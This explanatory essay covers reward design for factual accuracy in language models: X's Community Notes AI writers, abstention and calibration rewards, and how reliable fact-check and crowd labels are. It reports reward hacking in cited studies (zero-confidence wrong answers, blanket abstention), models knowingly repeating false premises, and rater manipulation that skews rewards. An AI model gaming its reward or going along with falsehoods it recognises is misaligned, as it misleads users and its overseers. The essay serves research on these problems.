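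The closest known case is CN Grok, a version of Grok that the Community Notes team uses to write notes. Miller and colleagues say its developers trained it further on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgement and presentation. The training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful". They don't disclose the reward or the training method, so CN Grok may have learned from predicted helpfulness scores, as RLCF proposes, or by copying successful notes. Three of the people behind the RLCF proposal also worked on the new system, so the first possibility is plausible but unconfirmed.

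CN Grok is part of a system called the Community Writer. For each post, CN Grok and an ordinary version of Grok each research the claim and draft up to three notes. A small model trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each version. Another specially trained Grok model, the Helpfulness Rejector, predicts whether raters would approve the note and discards weak ones. This model does much the same job as RLCF's reward model, although Miller and colleagues describe it only as a filter.

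The published results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much CN Grok's special training contributed. The company should be able to find out, because on a random 10% of posts it let the system submit the ordinary Grok's note alongside CN Grok's.

X has also tested a more direct feedback loop called Collaborative Notes, launched in February 2026, which lets experienced contributors ask for an AI draft and suggest changes. Coleman described the feature as "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). That is a statement of intent, and it is unclear whether the suggestions already change Grok's parameters.

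Anyone can download the notes and ratings, but Miller and colleagues state that X prohibits the use of its programming interfaces or content to train "a foundation or frontier model". Outsiders may still be able to build small models that predict ratings. A competing developer would probably need X's permission to apply RLCF to its main chatbot, while Grok's developer belongs to the same company as X.

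This concentration weakens the argument from legitimacy. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several elections, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she supports crowdsourced corrections as a way to reach people who dismiss official ones. But X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme, and DiResta notes that X's owner often amplifies election conspiracy theories. Miller's team replies that the Community Writer follows the same rules as any other AI writer and that people still decide which notes appear. However, people can only choose among the notes they are offered, and the Community Writer supplied 41% of those in June 2026.

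### What the proposal's own supporters worry about

Li and colleagues worry most about notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. A model trained to earn high ratings may learn to sound neutral and well informed because raters notice those qualities. As models improve, they could also assemble an impressive list of sources for nearly any claim, and a volunteer who spends a minute on a note may not notice if the claim is wrong. Li's team suggests giving raters AI assistants that look for a note's flaws and argue for and against it.

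Bland writing is a danger because the safest way to please people with opposing politics may be to say little. The novelty reward and the continued presence of human writers, who often know things that a web search misses, are meant to counter this. But Li and colleagues also fear that people will stop writing notes if machines write one on every post before they do.

A third worry is that AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. X now limits how many notes each AI writer may submit per day. The limit depends on the writer's recent displayed notes minus its rejected ones, as a share of all its notes. At 10% it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may submit 500. The Community Writer also withdraws its own notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings.

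These rules save volunteers' time, but they have side effects for anyone who trains on the results. The limits reward every operator for pleasing raters, even one whose model was not trained with RLCF. Many poor notes disappear through early withdrawal before they receive a "not helpful" status, so the data contain fewer clear examples of failure. Since the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes in June 2026, a model trained on recent successes would largely copy another model that had already learned from the same raters.

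### Why agreement is not the same as truth

The bridging formula has no term for accuracy. A note's helpfulness score reflects whatever raters on both sides like about it, which could be a correct fact, a clear sentence, a familiar source or a polite tone. Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the formula, observe that raters may reject a well-sourced note because it sounds combative, and may approve a weak one because it appeals to their assumptions. Bridging removes much of the second problem when only one side holds the assumption. It doesn't correct mistakes that both sides share, and many popular misconceptions, such as the belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice, are not partisan.

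There are still good reasons to expect notes approved across political lines to be accurate. Jay Baxter, who led work on the algorithm, argues that people who disagree strongly tend to approve the same note only when it is very accurate. Opponents look for errors, so their approval is evidence of accuracy. That evidence is weaker on subjects that divide nobody, where Baxter concedes that people will accept notes with poorer writing or sources. Outside checks of displayed notes have been encouraging on some subjects, including Covid vaccines. But those notes came mostly from people who weren't optimising against a model of the raters, so their accuracy may not carry over to RLCF.

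Twitter's surveys can't settle the question either. Wojcik and colleagues call a note "objectively informative" if people who see it agree less with the post. A false note that made readers doubt a true post would pass that test. Supernotes has the same problem. Its filters check tone, speculation, length and links, but not whether the note is right. The Supernote on medical debt includes the unqualified claim that the president lacks the power to cancel it, based on a ruling about student loans. That claim may be legally correct, but the jury only predicted whether raters would like it.

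A low score is an even worse guide to whether a note is true. Raters reject accurate notes on obvious jokes because the notes seem unnecessary. They also disagree over broad political statements. Asterisk's interviewer observed that notes saying the 2020 election was decided fairly tended to be polarised, while notes about a specific statistic or an old photograph got wider support. Coleman defends leaving a correct note hidden in such cases, because showing it may persuade nobody and could reduce trust in the system.

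That is a reasonable policy for a label under a post, where X can show nothing. A chatbot has to say something when a user asks about the 2020 election, and rewarding it for predicted agreement would encourage it to be vague even if it had the facts. Human raters also see notes before the public does and can catch what the reward model missed, whereas a chatbot's answer goes straight to the user.

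## The case for rewarding answers checked against evidence, and admitted uncertainty

Both proposals so far train a model on other people's judgements, either an editor's verdict on a claim or raters' assessments of a note. Supporters of a third view would reward a model for answers that match the evidence and for admitting when it doesn't know. Verdicts and notes could still point to evidence, but the model would not be rewarded just for agreeing with them.

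One argument for this view is that correcting popular falsehoods solves only part of the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. These errors come from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Fact-checkers rarely publish verdicts on such errors. Later training has to teach the model not to guess, but the usual way of scoring answers rewards guessing.

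### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a wild guess has some chance of being right, so guessing always scores better on average than abstaining.

If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining earns 0, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *k*, answering is worth

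*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

and this is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A model that is 60% sure the bombing footage is two years old should therefore answer under some scoring schemes and abstain under others:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above | Average reward for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
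| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about a lift's weight limit. Kalai's team proposes stating the scoring scheme in the question, so that a model can hold back when a wrong guess would do harm. They tried this with four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by abstaining on every question.

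The same experiment suggests why developers have been slow to fix this. Kalai and colleagues added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It cut Grok 4's score from 49% to 36% under ordinary grading, but raised its average score from 0.22 to 0.26 when each wrong answer lost a point and the prompt explained the penalty. Most of the popular benchmarks the team reviewed give no credit for abstaining.

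### Training a model to say "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this arithmetic in training, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, training favours the abstentions. If some attempts are correct, they score highest and the model learns to answer.

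The team trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, then tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The results below are averages over all four sets for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it was given retrieved documents to read.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −17.8 |
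| Fine-tuning with some "I don't know" targets | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
| Reward of +1 or −1, abstention counted as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

TruthRL produces about 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward, but 29 fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade for most uses, including questions about news. On CRAG itself, wrong answers fell from 43.5% with prompting to 19.4% with TruthRL, and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

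"I don't know" labels are hard to get from a fact-check archive, as the third row of the table shows. Wei's team created such labels by having the model answer each question 256 times and relabelling the question only if every answer was wrong. The label therefore depends on what a particular model knows. A fact-checker's "unproven" describes the public evidence, and a model may not know something that has been thoroughly proven.

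Wei's team also tried paying the model 0.5 for each abstention, and charging it 0.5. Both made the result on CRAG worse by the team's main measure, correct minus wrong:

| Reward for abstaining | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Whether rewarding abstention helps depends on the final measure. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining raises the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile from 50% to 75%, so the model loses on a measure that sets this threshold at 50%. If the final measure also gives half a point for abstaining, the model trained with that reward wins by about 52 to 49. Penalizing abstention does worse than the neutral reward even on a measure that also penalizes abstention. A developer who thinks a false answer about the news is much worse than no answer could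 reasonably choose to reward abstention.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

Answering "I don't know" also leaves out information. A model that assigns 60% probability to a date for the video could report that, which a journalist might find useful. Models don't do this reliably on their own. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56, close to chance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters' preference for confident answers in preference training may make this worse.

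A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated confidence so that a model does best, on average, by stating its true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. If the model states confidence *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. For an answer with a true probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

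The model's choice of *q* doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. When the true probability is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for answering "60%", 0.33 for "90%" and 0.40 for "100%".

If training uses only this penalty, a model can avoid it by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A small model trained only on the Brier score ended up with almost no correct answers, even on easy mathematics problems, where ordinary training reached 95%. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

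Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. A model that states its true probability then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) on average, or *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its true probability. If the penalty counts double, however, the average becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. On questions that hard, the model scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan's team found that accuracy on the hardest questions in one dataset fell from 21% to under 10% with the doubled penalty.

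Damani's team tested their reward on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. Ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. The new reward reduced the gap to 3 points and barely changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training). On six other question sets, the gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with ordinary training, which is much better but still far from calibrated.

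Work from 2026 has narrowed this gap only a little. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer separately. The training penalises any difference between the two when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. After training on mathematics, two small models had gaps of 16 and 17 points on other kinds of questions, including factual ones, compared with 20 and 22 points for Damani's method. However, one model's confidence had an AUC of 0.54 on those questions, so it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 47% of the time and always reports 47% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers to trust.

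### What verdicts and note statuses can teach about confidence

PolitiFact's "half true" rating describes what a claim contains, so the site's six ratings shouldn't be turned into six probabilities, with "false" near 0% and "half true" near 50%. Suppose a mayor says that burglaries fell by 10% because of her curfew, and the records confirm the fall but nothing connects it to the curfew. A fact-checker can be certain that this claim is half true. Nobody would call "This coin will land heads" half true, although its probability is 50%.

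A model trained on the converted ratings would learn to report 50% confidence in claims it can judge with near certainty. Splitting the claim avoids this. The model could report 98% confidence in the fall and 10% in the curfew as its cause, and a developer could score each number separately. Someone would have to label each part, because a single verdict covers only the whole claim. The reward schemes that Tan's team analysed also assume that an answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and the team leaves partial credit to future research.

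A developer could also train the model to predict the rating, for example "70% half true, 20% mostly false, 10% mostly true". This doesn't require reinforcement learning, because the archive contains the rating. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the label is known, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less noise. The resulting probabilities could be well calibrated, but they would be forecasts of what PolitiFact's editors will decide. They would also reflect the mix of claims that fact-checkers choose, which contains far more falsehoods than ordinary conversation.

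Note statuses are even less suitable as probabilities. A helpfulness score of 0.40 is enough for X to display a note, but it doesn't mean that the note has a 40% chance of being accurate. A status of "Needs More Ratings" doesn't mean that the facts are uncertain, either. If a developer used unresolved notes as examples of when to say "I don't know", the model would learn to say it about the 2020 election because raters were divided over it. FEVER's "not enough information" label suits this training better, but it means only that Wikipedia's text doesn't settle the claim, and a model with a search engine might settle it in seconds.

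### Knowing that a claim is false and not saying so

Even a well-calibrated model can be dishonest if it leaves out a correction it is able to give. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft 300 requests that each contained a false premise, and had people check them. One asks for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", although the car reached customers in 2012. The team tested eight models on each request alone, then on the same request inside a routine task, with details such as "I'm writing a literature review", a required format and an instruction to stick to what was asked. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date in the plain version, but in the task version it wrote a formal paragraph about the car's debut in 2008.

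On their own, the requests drew corrections 80% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For each premise a model had corrected, Chen's team then tried up to ten task versions and counted the correction as suppressed if the model went along with the error in any of them. The share of corrections suppressed ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

Those figures describe the worst of ten attempts, so they overstate how often a user would encounter the problem. With a single task prompt, six of the models repeated the falsehood as fact in 4% to 60% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% for the plain request. GPT-5.1 did so in 30% of cases, which is still high for a model that corrected 96% of the premises when given them alone.

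Instructions against extra commentary did the most damage of any single component, followed by length limits. GPT-5.1 complied 90% of the time when a prompt told it to state the premise as fact without caveats. That prompt is a weaker test of honesty, because the user has practically asked the model not to correct the premise.

Chen and colleagues also measured how surprising the false words were to one open model. They were about equally surprising in both versions, with a correlation of 0.96 across 134 premises. The team concludes that the model registers the error and then goes along with it. The measurement suggests that the task didn't change how the model read the claim, but the model's correction of the same claim when asked directly is better evidence that it knew the claim was false.

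A reward based on direct questions would miss this failure, since these models would score very well on them. Training for honesty would need to include false claims within ordinary tasks and reward the model for pointing them out. Fact-check archives could supply many false claims that people really repeat. As with immunization, the training set would also need true claims, or the model might learn to challenge those too. Telling a model to check facts isn't enough. When Chen's team added that instruction, the open model corrected only about a fifth of the false premises it had let pass.

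### Who supplies the reference answer

All these rewards require someone or something to decide whether an answer is right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes standard reinforcement learning of this kind as using rewards that a program can verify. Damani's team compared the model's answer with the reference answer letter by letter, which works for a name or a date but not for whether a border policy has failed. On the first evening after a bombing, there may be no reference answer for the video either.

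Supporters can reply that this is when a model should abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some questions are inherently unanswerable, but that a model can still avoid false answers by declining to answer. Deciding which questions are unanswerable is difficult, because a public dispute doesn't make a question open. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence settles it, and this is part of a fact-checker's job.

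For breaking news, a developer could wait until the facts are established, such as the date a video was filmed, and then train the model on only the evidence available the first evening. The developer could score the model's stated confidence against what emerged later. This would teach the model how often early reports turn out to be true. It wouldn't help with disputes that never get settled.

The quality of the checker matters as much as the reward. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge the answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based program, the model being trained learned to abstain on nearly everything. Wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the score, correct minus wrong, was −3.6, so almost no answers were correct.

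Tan and colleagues warn that smaller errors in checking also distort confidence. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for accurately predicting whether the checker will approve its answer. If the checker wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten and never approves a wrong one, a model that is certain and right scores highest by stating 90% confidence. If the checker consistently approves a popular misconception, the model scores highest by repeating it with full confidence.

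An automatic checker that searches the web may also find a fact-checker's article and copy its verdict, much as AI note writers rely on fact-checkers' work. The developer would then be training on expert verdicts without having chosen which experts to trust. The developer could test for this by blocking fact-checking sites from the checker's search and seeing how many rewards change. If few do, the checker is probably finding the evidence elsewhere. If many do, the third view depends on the first for those claims, and any errors in fact-checkers' labels will reach the model through the reward.

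## How accurate the labels are

The error rate of a set of labels depends on what counts as an error. A fact-checker can get the facts wrong. Two careful fact-checkers can also rate the same evidence differently, so what a model learns depends on whose ratings it is trained on. And a correct verdict can be attached to the wrong sentence, as in the GDP example, where shortening the claim changed its meaning. Researchers have mostly measured how often fact-checkers agree, because that takes only two sets of ratings, while checking whether the ratings are correct means repeating the fact-checkers' work.

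### Agreement between fact-checkers

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected more than 22,000 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022. Using software, they matched 749 of Snopes's claims, about 6%, to claims at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of these (70%). Lee's team then examined the other 228 by hand to find out why the ratings differed.

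| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer categories, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The two claims differed in a key fact | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

A difference in focus led Snopes and PolitiFact to rate differently a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim false, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

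Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely, and they do seem to agree on the facts. But the count of one contradiction in 749 pairs depends on how the team sorted the disagreements. According to an appendix to the study, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, a student first coded the reasons for them, the lead author grouped these reasons, and the whole team settled disputed cases by discussion. The team examined only pairs with different ratings. Some of the 521 pairs with identical ratings may have been about different claims too, since most verdicts on both sites are some form of "false" and unrelated claims will often get the same rating by chance.

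A developer who merges the two archives gets the raw ratings, which differ 30% of the time. Grouping "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" only lowers the disagreement to 26%.

An earlier comparison was less favourable. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. *FACTors* (2025), a paper introducing a newer fact-check dataset, puts this overlap at 77 statements, 49 of them with matching verdicts. Wikipedia's article *Fact checking* adds that another 22 ratings were close, which leaves six large disagreements. An early version of Lim's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.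 Lim considered this well below the usual standard for coding in social science.

Fact-checkers disagree mostly about statements in the middle of the scale. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared how the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated statements Donald Trump made as president. The *Post* rates false statements from one to four "Pinocchios". Across 109 statements, its ratings correlated at 0.45 with PolitiFact's. Agreement was almost perfect on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the *Post*'s ratings of PolitiFact's "half true" statements looked random. When Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, the *Post* gave him four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated the claim half true because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

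A fact-checker can call a statement false once the evidence contradicts it. To call it half true, the fact-checker must also weigh the accurate part against the misleading part, and the evidence doesn't determine how to do that. A developer could therefore keep only the verdicts at the ends of the scale, or accept a neighbouring rating as correct when scoring the model.

Agreement between fact-checkers also doesn't prove that they are correct, because they read each other's work. In at least one of the matched pairs, PolitiFact cited Snopes's article on the same claim. If both rely on the same source, they will share its mistakes. Markowitz and colleagues checked ten of the statements themselves without consulting any fact-checker. All four agreed on eight statements, and three of the four agreed on the other two. The results supported the published verdicts, but ten statements are too few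 to estimate an error rate.

### Correct verdicts on the wrong sentences

Software that matches claims automatically can miss a difference in a key fact, as it did in the 57 pairs. In one pair, Snopes rated "Five people died" during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as true, and PolitiFact rated a claim that only one person died that day as false. The verdicts are consistent, but the software treated the two claims as the same because they share most of their words. A developer who used such software to copy PolitiFact's verdict onto similar sentences from the web could label a true sentence false.

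These 57 pairs are 7.6% of all matches. A current language model would probably detect the difference between five deaths and one, but it might miss a change in who is speaking.

The one real contradiction in the study concerns a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" referred to immigrants and rated the claim mostly true. PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim mostly false. Both verdicts are about what Carson said, not whether the policy is a good idea. If a conversion script removes "Ben Carson said", the model learns that an opinion about deportation is mostly true or mostly false, depending on which site's archive it was trained on.

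### How well crowds judge accuracy

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary people with professionals on 207 news articles picked out by Facebook's software, many because it predicted they were misleading. Working separately, three freelance fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes researching each article. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 9%. The average correlation between their numerical accuracy ratings was 0.62, or 0.56 for political articles.

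The three fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' study agreed with one another much less than Snopes and PolitiFact did. One likely reason is that fact-checking organisations usually choose claims they expect to be able to settle, while these three had to rate whatever Facebook supplied. They also worked without seeing one another's conclusions. Allen and colleagues therefore advise against using a single fact-checker's ratings as the "ground truth" for machine learning.

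The crowd was 1,128 Americans recruited online, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening. For groups of eight people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans and shown the publisher's name, the average rating had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. For groups of 22, the correlation was 0.66, which was higher than the correlation between individual fact-checkers.

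The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's rating and so easier to match. By a rough calculation, the larger group's ratings have a correlation of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker's. That is still impressive for people who did no research, and ten such ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

The crowd was less accurate on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about. A group of 26 people told true articles from the rest with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 0.74 to 0.78 when they were not. Cheap crowd labels, like expert verdicts, are therefore most useful for claims with a clear answer.

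These results don't transfer directly to community notes, because Allen's team gave people random articles and asked about their accuracy, while contributors on X choose what to rate and judge whether a note is helpful. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) provides more direct evidence. It compared the classifications that note writers gave to posts with fact-checks that other users had posted in reply. The classifications agreed with the fact-checks on 80.2% of posts, and more often on misleading posts than on accurate ones. This comparison covers only the writers' choice between "misleading" and "not misleading", so a note with the right classification could still contain a wrong explanation.

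In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, a team working with an infectious disease doctor and a virologist checked the explanations in community notes on Covid vaccines from December 2022 to December 2023. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that the team judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Nearly half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

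CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* gives the sample size as 205 notes, so 0.5% means one inaccurate note. The reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before they discussed their differences. With a sample this size, the share of accurate notes on the subject could plausibly be from 94% to 99%.

The sample appears to consist of displayed notes, so the result doesn't extend to the unresolved notes that make up most of X's data. It probably doesn't extend to harder subjects either. Allen and Ayers, two members of the research team, attribute the high accuracy partly to the notes' focus on clear factual errors, such as the belief that vaccines contain 5G chips (*X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*). *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) found that X was less likely to display notes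 on vaccine claims that people considered harder to check. A developer who trains on displayed notes about vaccines will therefore get few false statements, but also few difficult cases.

### Good notes that the algorithm hides

Checking the accuracy of displayed notes doesn't show how many good notes X failed to display. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this by running X's published code on simulated ratings. The researchers gave each simulated note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, generated ratings from simulated raters, and compared the notes the algorithm displayed with the ones that were truly helpful.

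The Community Notes algorithm did well in an easy test with 2,000 notes, 2,000 raters and a rating from every rater on every note. It hid 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it displayed were unhelpful. Truong's team then built datasets of 20,000 notes that copied the uneven pattern of real ratings, in which some notes get far more attention than others. On these datasets, the algorithm hid more than 40% of the helpful notes under most conditions and 30 to 40% under the mildest. When raters differed widely in leniency, it hid more than 80%.

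The opposite error, displaying unhelpful notes, depended on how partisan the notes were. When notes were strongly polarised, nearly 80% of those displayed were unhelpful by the team's definition. All the raters in these tests were honest.

A note counts as "helpful" here if the researchers set its true helpfulness above 0.4, the same threshold that X applies to its estimates. This doesn't mean the note is accurate, and a note at 0.39 counts as unhelpful. Under the mildest conditions, many of the errors involved notes close to the threshold, and the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those a perfect algorithm would have displayed. The simulation doesn't contradict the *JAMA* result, because an algorithm can hide a large share of good notes while displaying mostly accurate ones.

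When a developer uses supervised fine-tuning on displayed notes, hidden notes are mainly lost data. Treating every hidden note as a bad example does more damage, because the model would then learn to avoid writing many notes that deserved to appear.

### What manipulation would do to a reward

Truong and colleagues next added dishonest raters, some of whom voted down notes they thought helpful enough to be displayed. When these raters made up about 12% of all raters and did this every time, every note the algorithm displayed was unhelpful. X's filter is supposed to drop raters who often disagree with the provisional results, but once there were enough dishonest raters, they shifted those results and the filter no longer identified them.

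Other raters targeted only helpful notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they hid every such note without affecting notes from the other side. The share they needed depended on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes those raters chose to rate. Under the most vulnerable conditions, 5% was enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes.

Five percent of X's raters would be more than 50,000 accounts, but a real group would probably need far fewer. The simulation spread the dishonest raters randomly over all the notes, while a real group could concentrate on a few dozen.

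Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes evidence that X users worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from posts by Conservative Party accounts. Notes disappeared at an unusually high rate from 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. Indicator could not establish who organized the effort. The operation resembles the Telegram campaign against the note on Jacqueline Kennedy, but it targeted notes on a party's posts during an election.

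In a training set of displayed notes, such an attack only removes some examples, but with RLCF it could change which notes the model learns to write. Suppose honest raters would give an accurate correction of a candidate's statistic a helpfulness score of 0.45, and a vague note on the same post 0.35. If a group keeps voting down accurate notes about the candidate's party, the reward model might learn to predict 0.25 for the correction, and training would then favour the vague note.

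If a group of raters votes down notes that correct one party, the resulting errors all favor that party. Random rating errors tend to cancel out over thousands of notes, but these don't, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help. The reward model could also learn that notes correcting this party tend to fail, and apply that to posts whose notes the group never rated.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in how many of one side's notes are displayed. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm displayed fell from around 20% to 1%. However, the algorithm's estimates of a note's viewpoint can be inaccurate, so a developer would need another way to tell which side a note belongs to. Developers could also set aside notes that stopped being displayed after a burst of negative ratings, and have someone check them before they enter the training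 data.

### Ratings of whole outlets

Verdicts and notes cover only a small part of the web. It takes less work to rate each publisher and give every article its publisher's rating. One popular source of these ratings is Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates nearly 10,000 outlets for political bias and factual reporting.

Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) ratings don't meet academic standards. They call the ratings one person's opinions and point out that MBFC itself says its method is not scientifically tested. MBFC scores outlets' factual reporting from 0 to 10, with lower scores for better outlets, but users can download only six broad categories of uneven width. "High" covers scores from 0.1 to 1.9, while "mostly factual" covers 2.0 to 4.4, and MBFC doesn't explain the difference.

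MBFC's separate credibility rating also counts factors that have little to do with accuracy. An outlet gets 3 points for "high" factual reporting, 2 for a slight political lean and 1 for medium web traffic. These 6 points are enough for "high credibility". If the same outlet published the same articles from a country with limited press freedom, it would lose a point and drop to "medium".

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues go further and argue that the ratings reproduce the views of a ruling class. The ratings have measurement problems whether or not that is true. Still, outlet ratings do contain some information. Allen and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowds' trust in news publishers closely matched the ratings of professional fact-checkers. But they consider such ratings too coarse to classify individual articles, because article quality varies a lot within an outlet.

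Applying an outlet's rating to all its articles is also too coarse for most training. If a developer labelled sentences by outlet, a correct football score on an unreliable website would count as false, and a politician's false claim quoted in a reliable newspaper would count as true. Outlet ratings are more defensible for choosing which websites to include in a pretraining corpus, because that doesn't label any particular sentence as true.

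Ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) can't serve as an independent check on fact-checkers, since failed fact-checks make up 40% of MBFC's factual score. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) nevertheless used MBFC and a similar chart to assess the reliability of 25 fact-checkers that appear in Google's search tool. The 14 with a rating from either source were all rated trustworthy, but the other 11 had no rating.

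### Verdicts that go out of date

A label can also be correct on the day of publication and wrong later. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the same claim false and noted that Snopes had found it unproven at the time. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and count 13 such cases among their 749 matches.

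A model trained on Snopes's label would learn that the question was still open. If the developer used "unproven" verdicts as examples of when to say "I don't know", the model would abstain on a claim that another fact-checker had since settled. The count of 13 includes only claims that both organisations checked. Only one of them checked the great majority of claims, so for those a developer has no second verdict to compare with the first and could miss that it is out of date.

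Some labels become wrong because the world changes, even though the original evidence still holds. "Members of Congress haven't had a pay raise since 2009" was true when Snopes and PolitiFact checked it in 2022, but it will become false with the next raise. Snopes has a separate "Outdated" rating for claims that later events have made out of date, and a script that keeps only claims rated "true" or "false" would discard them.

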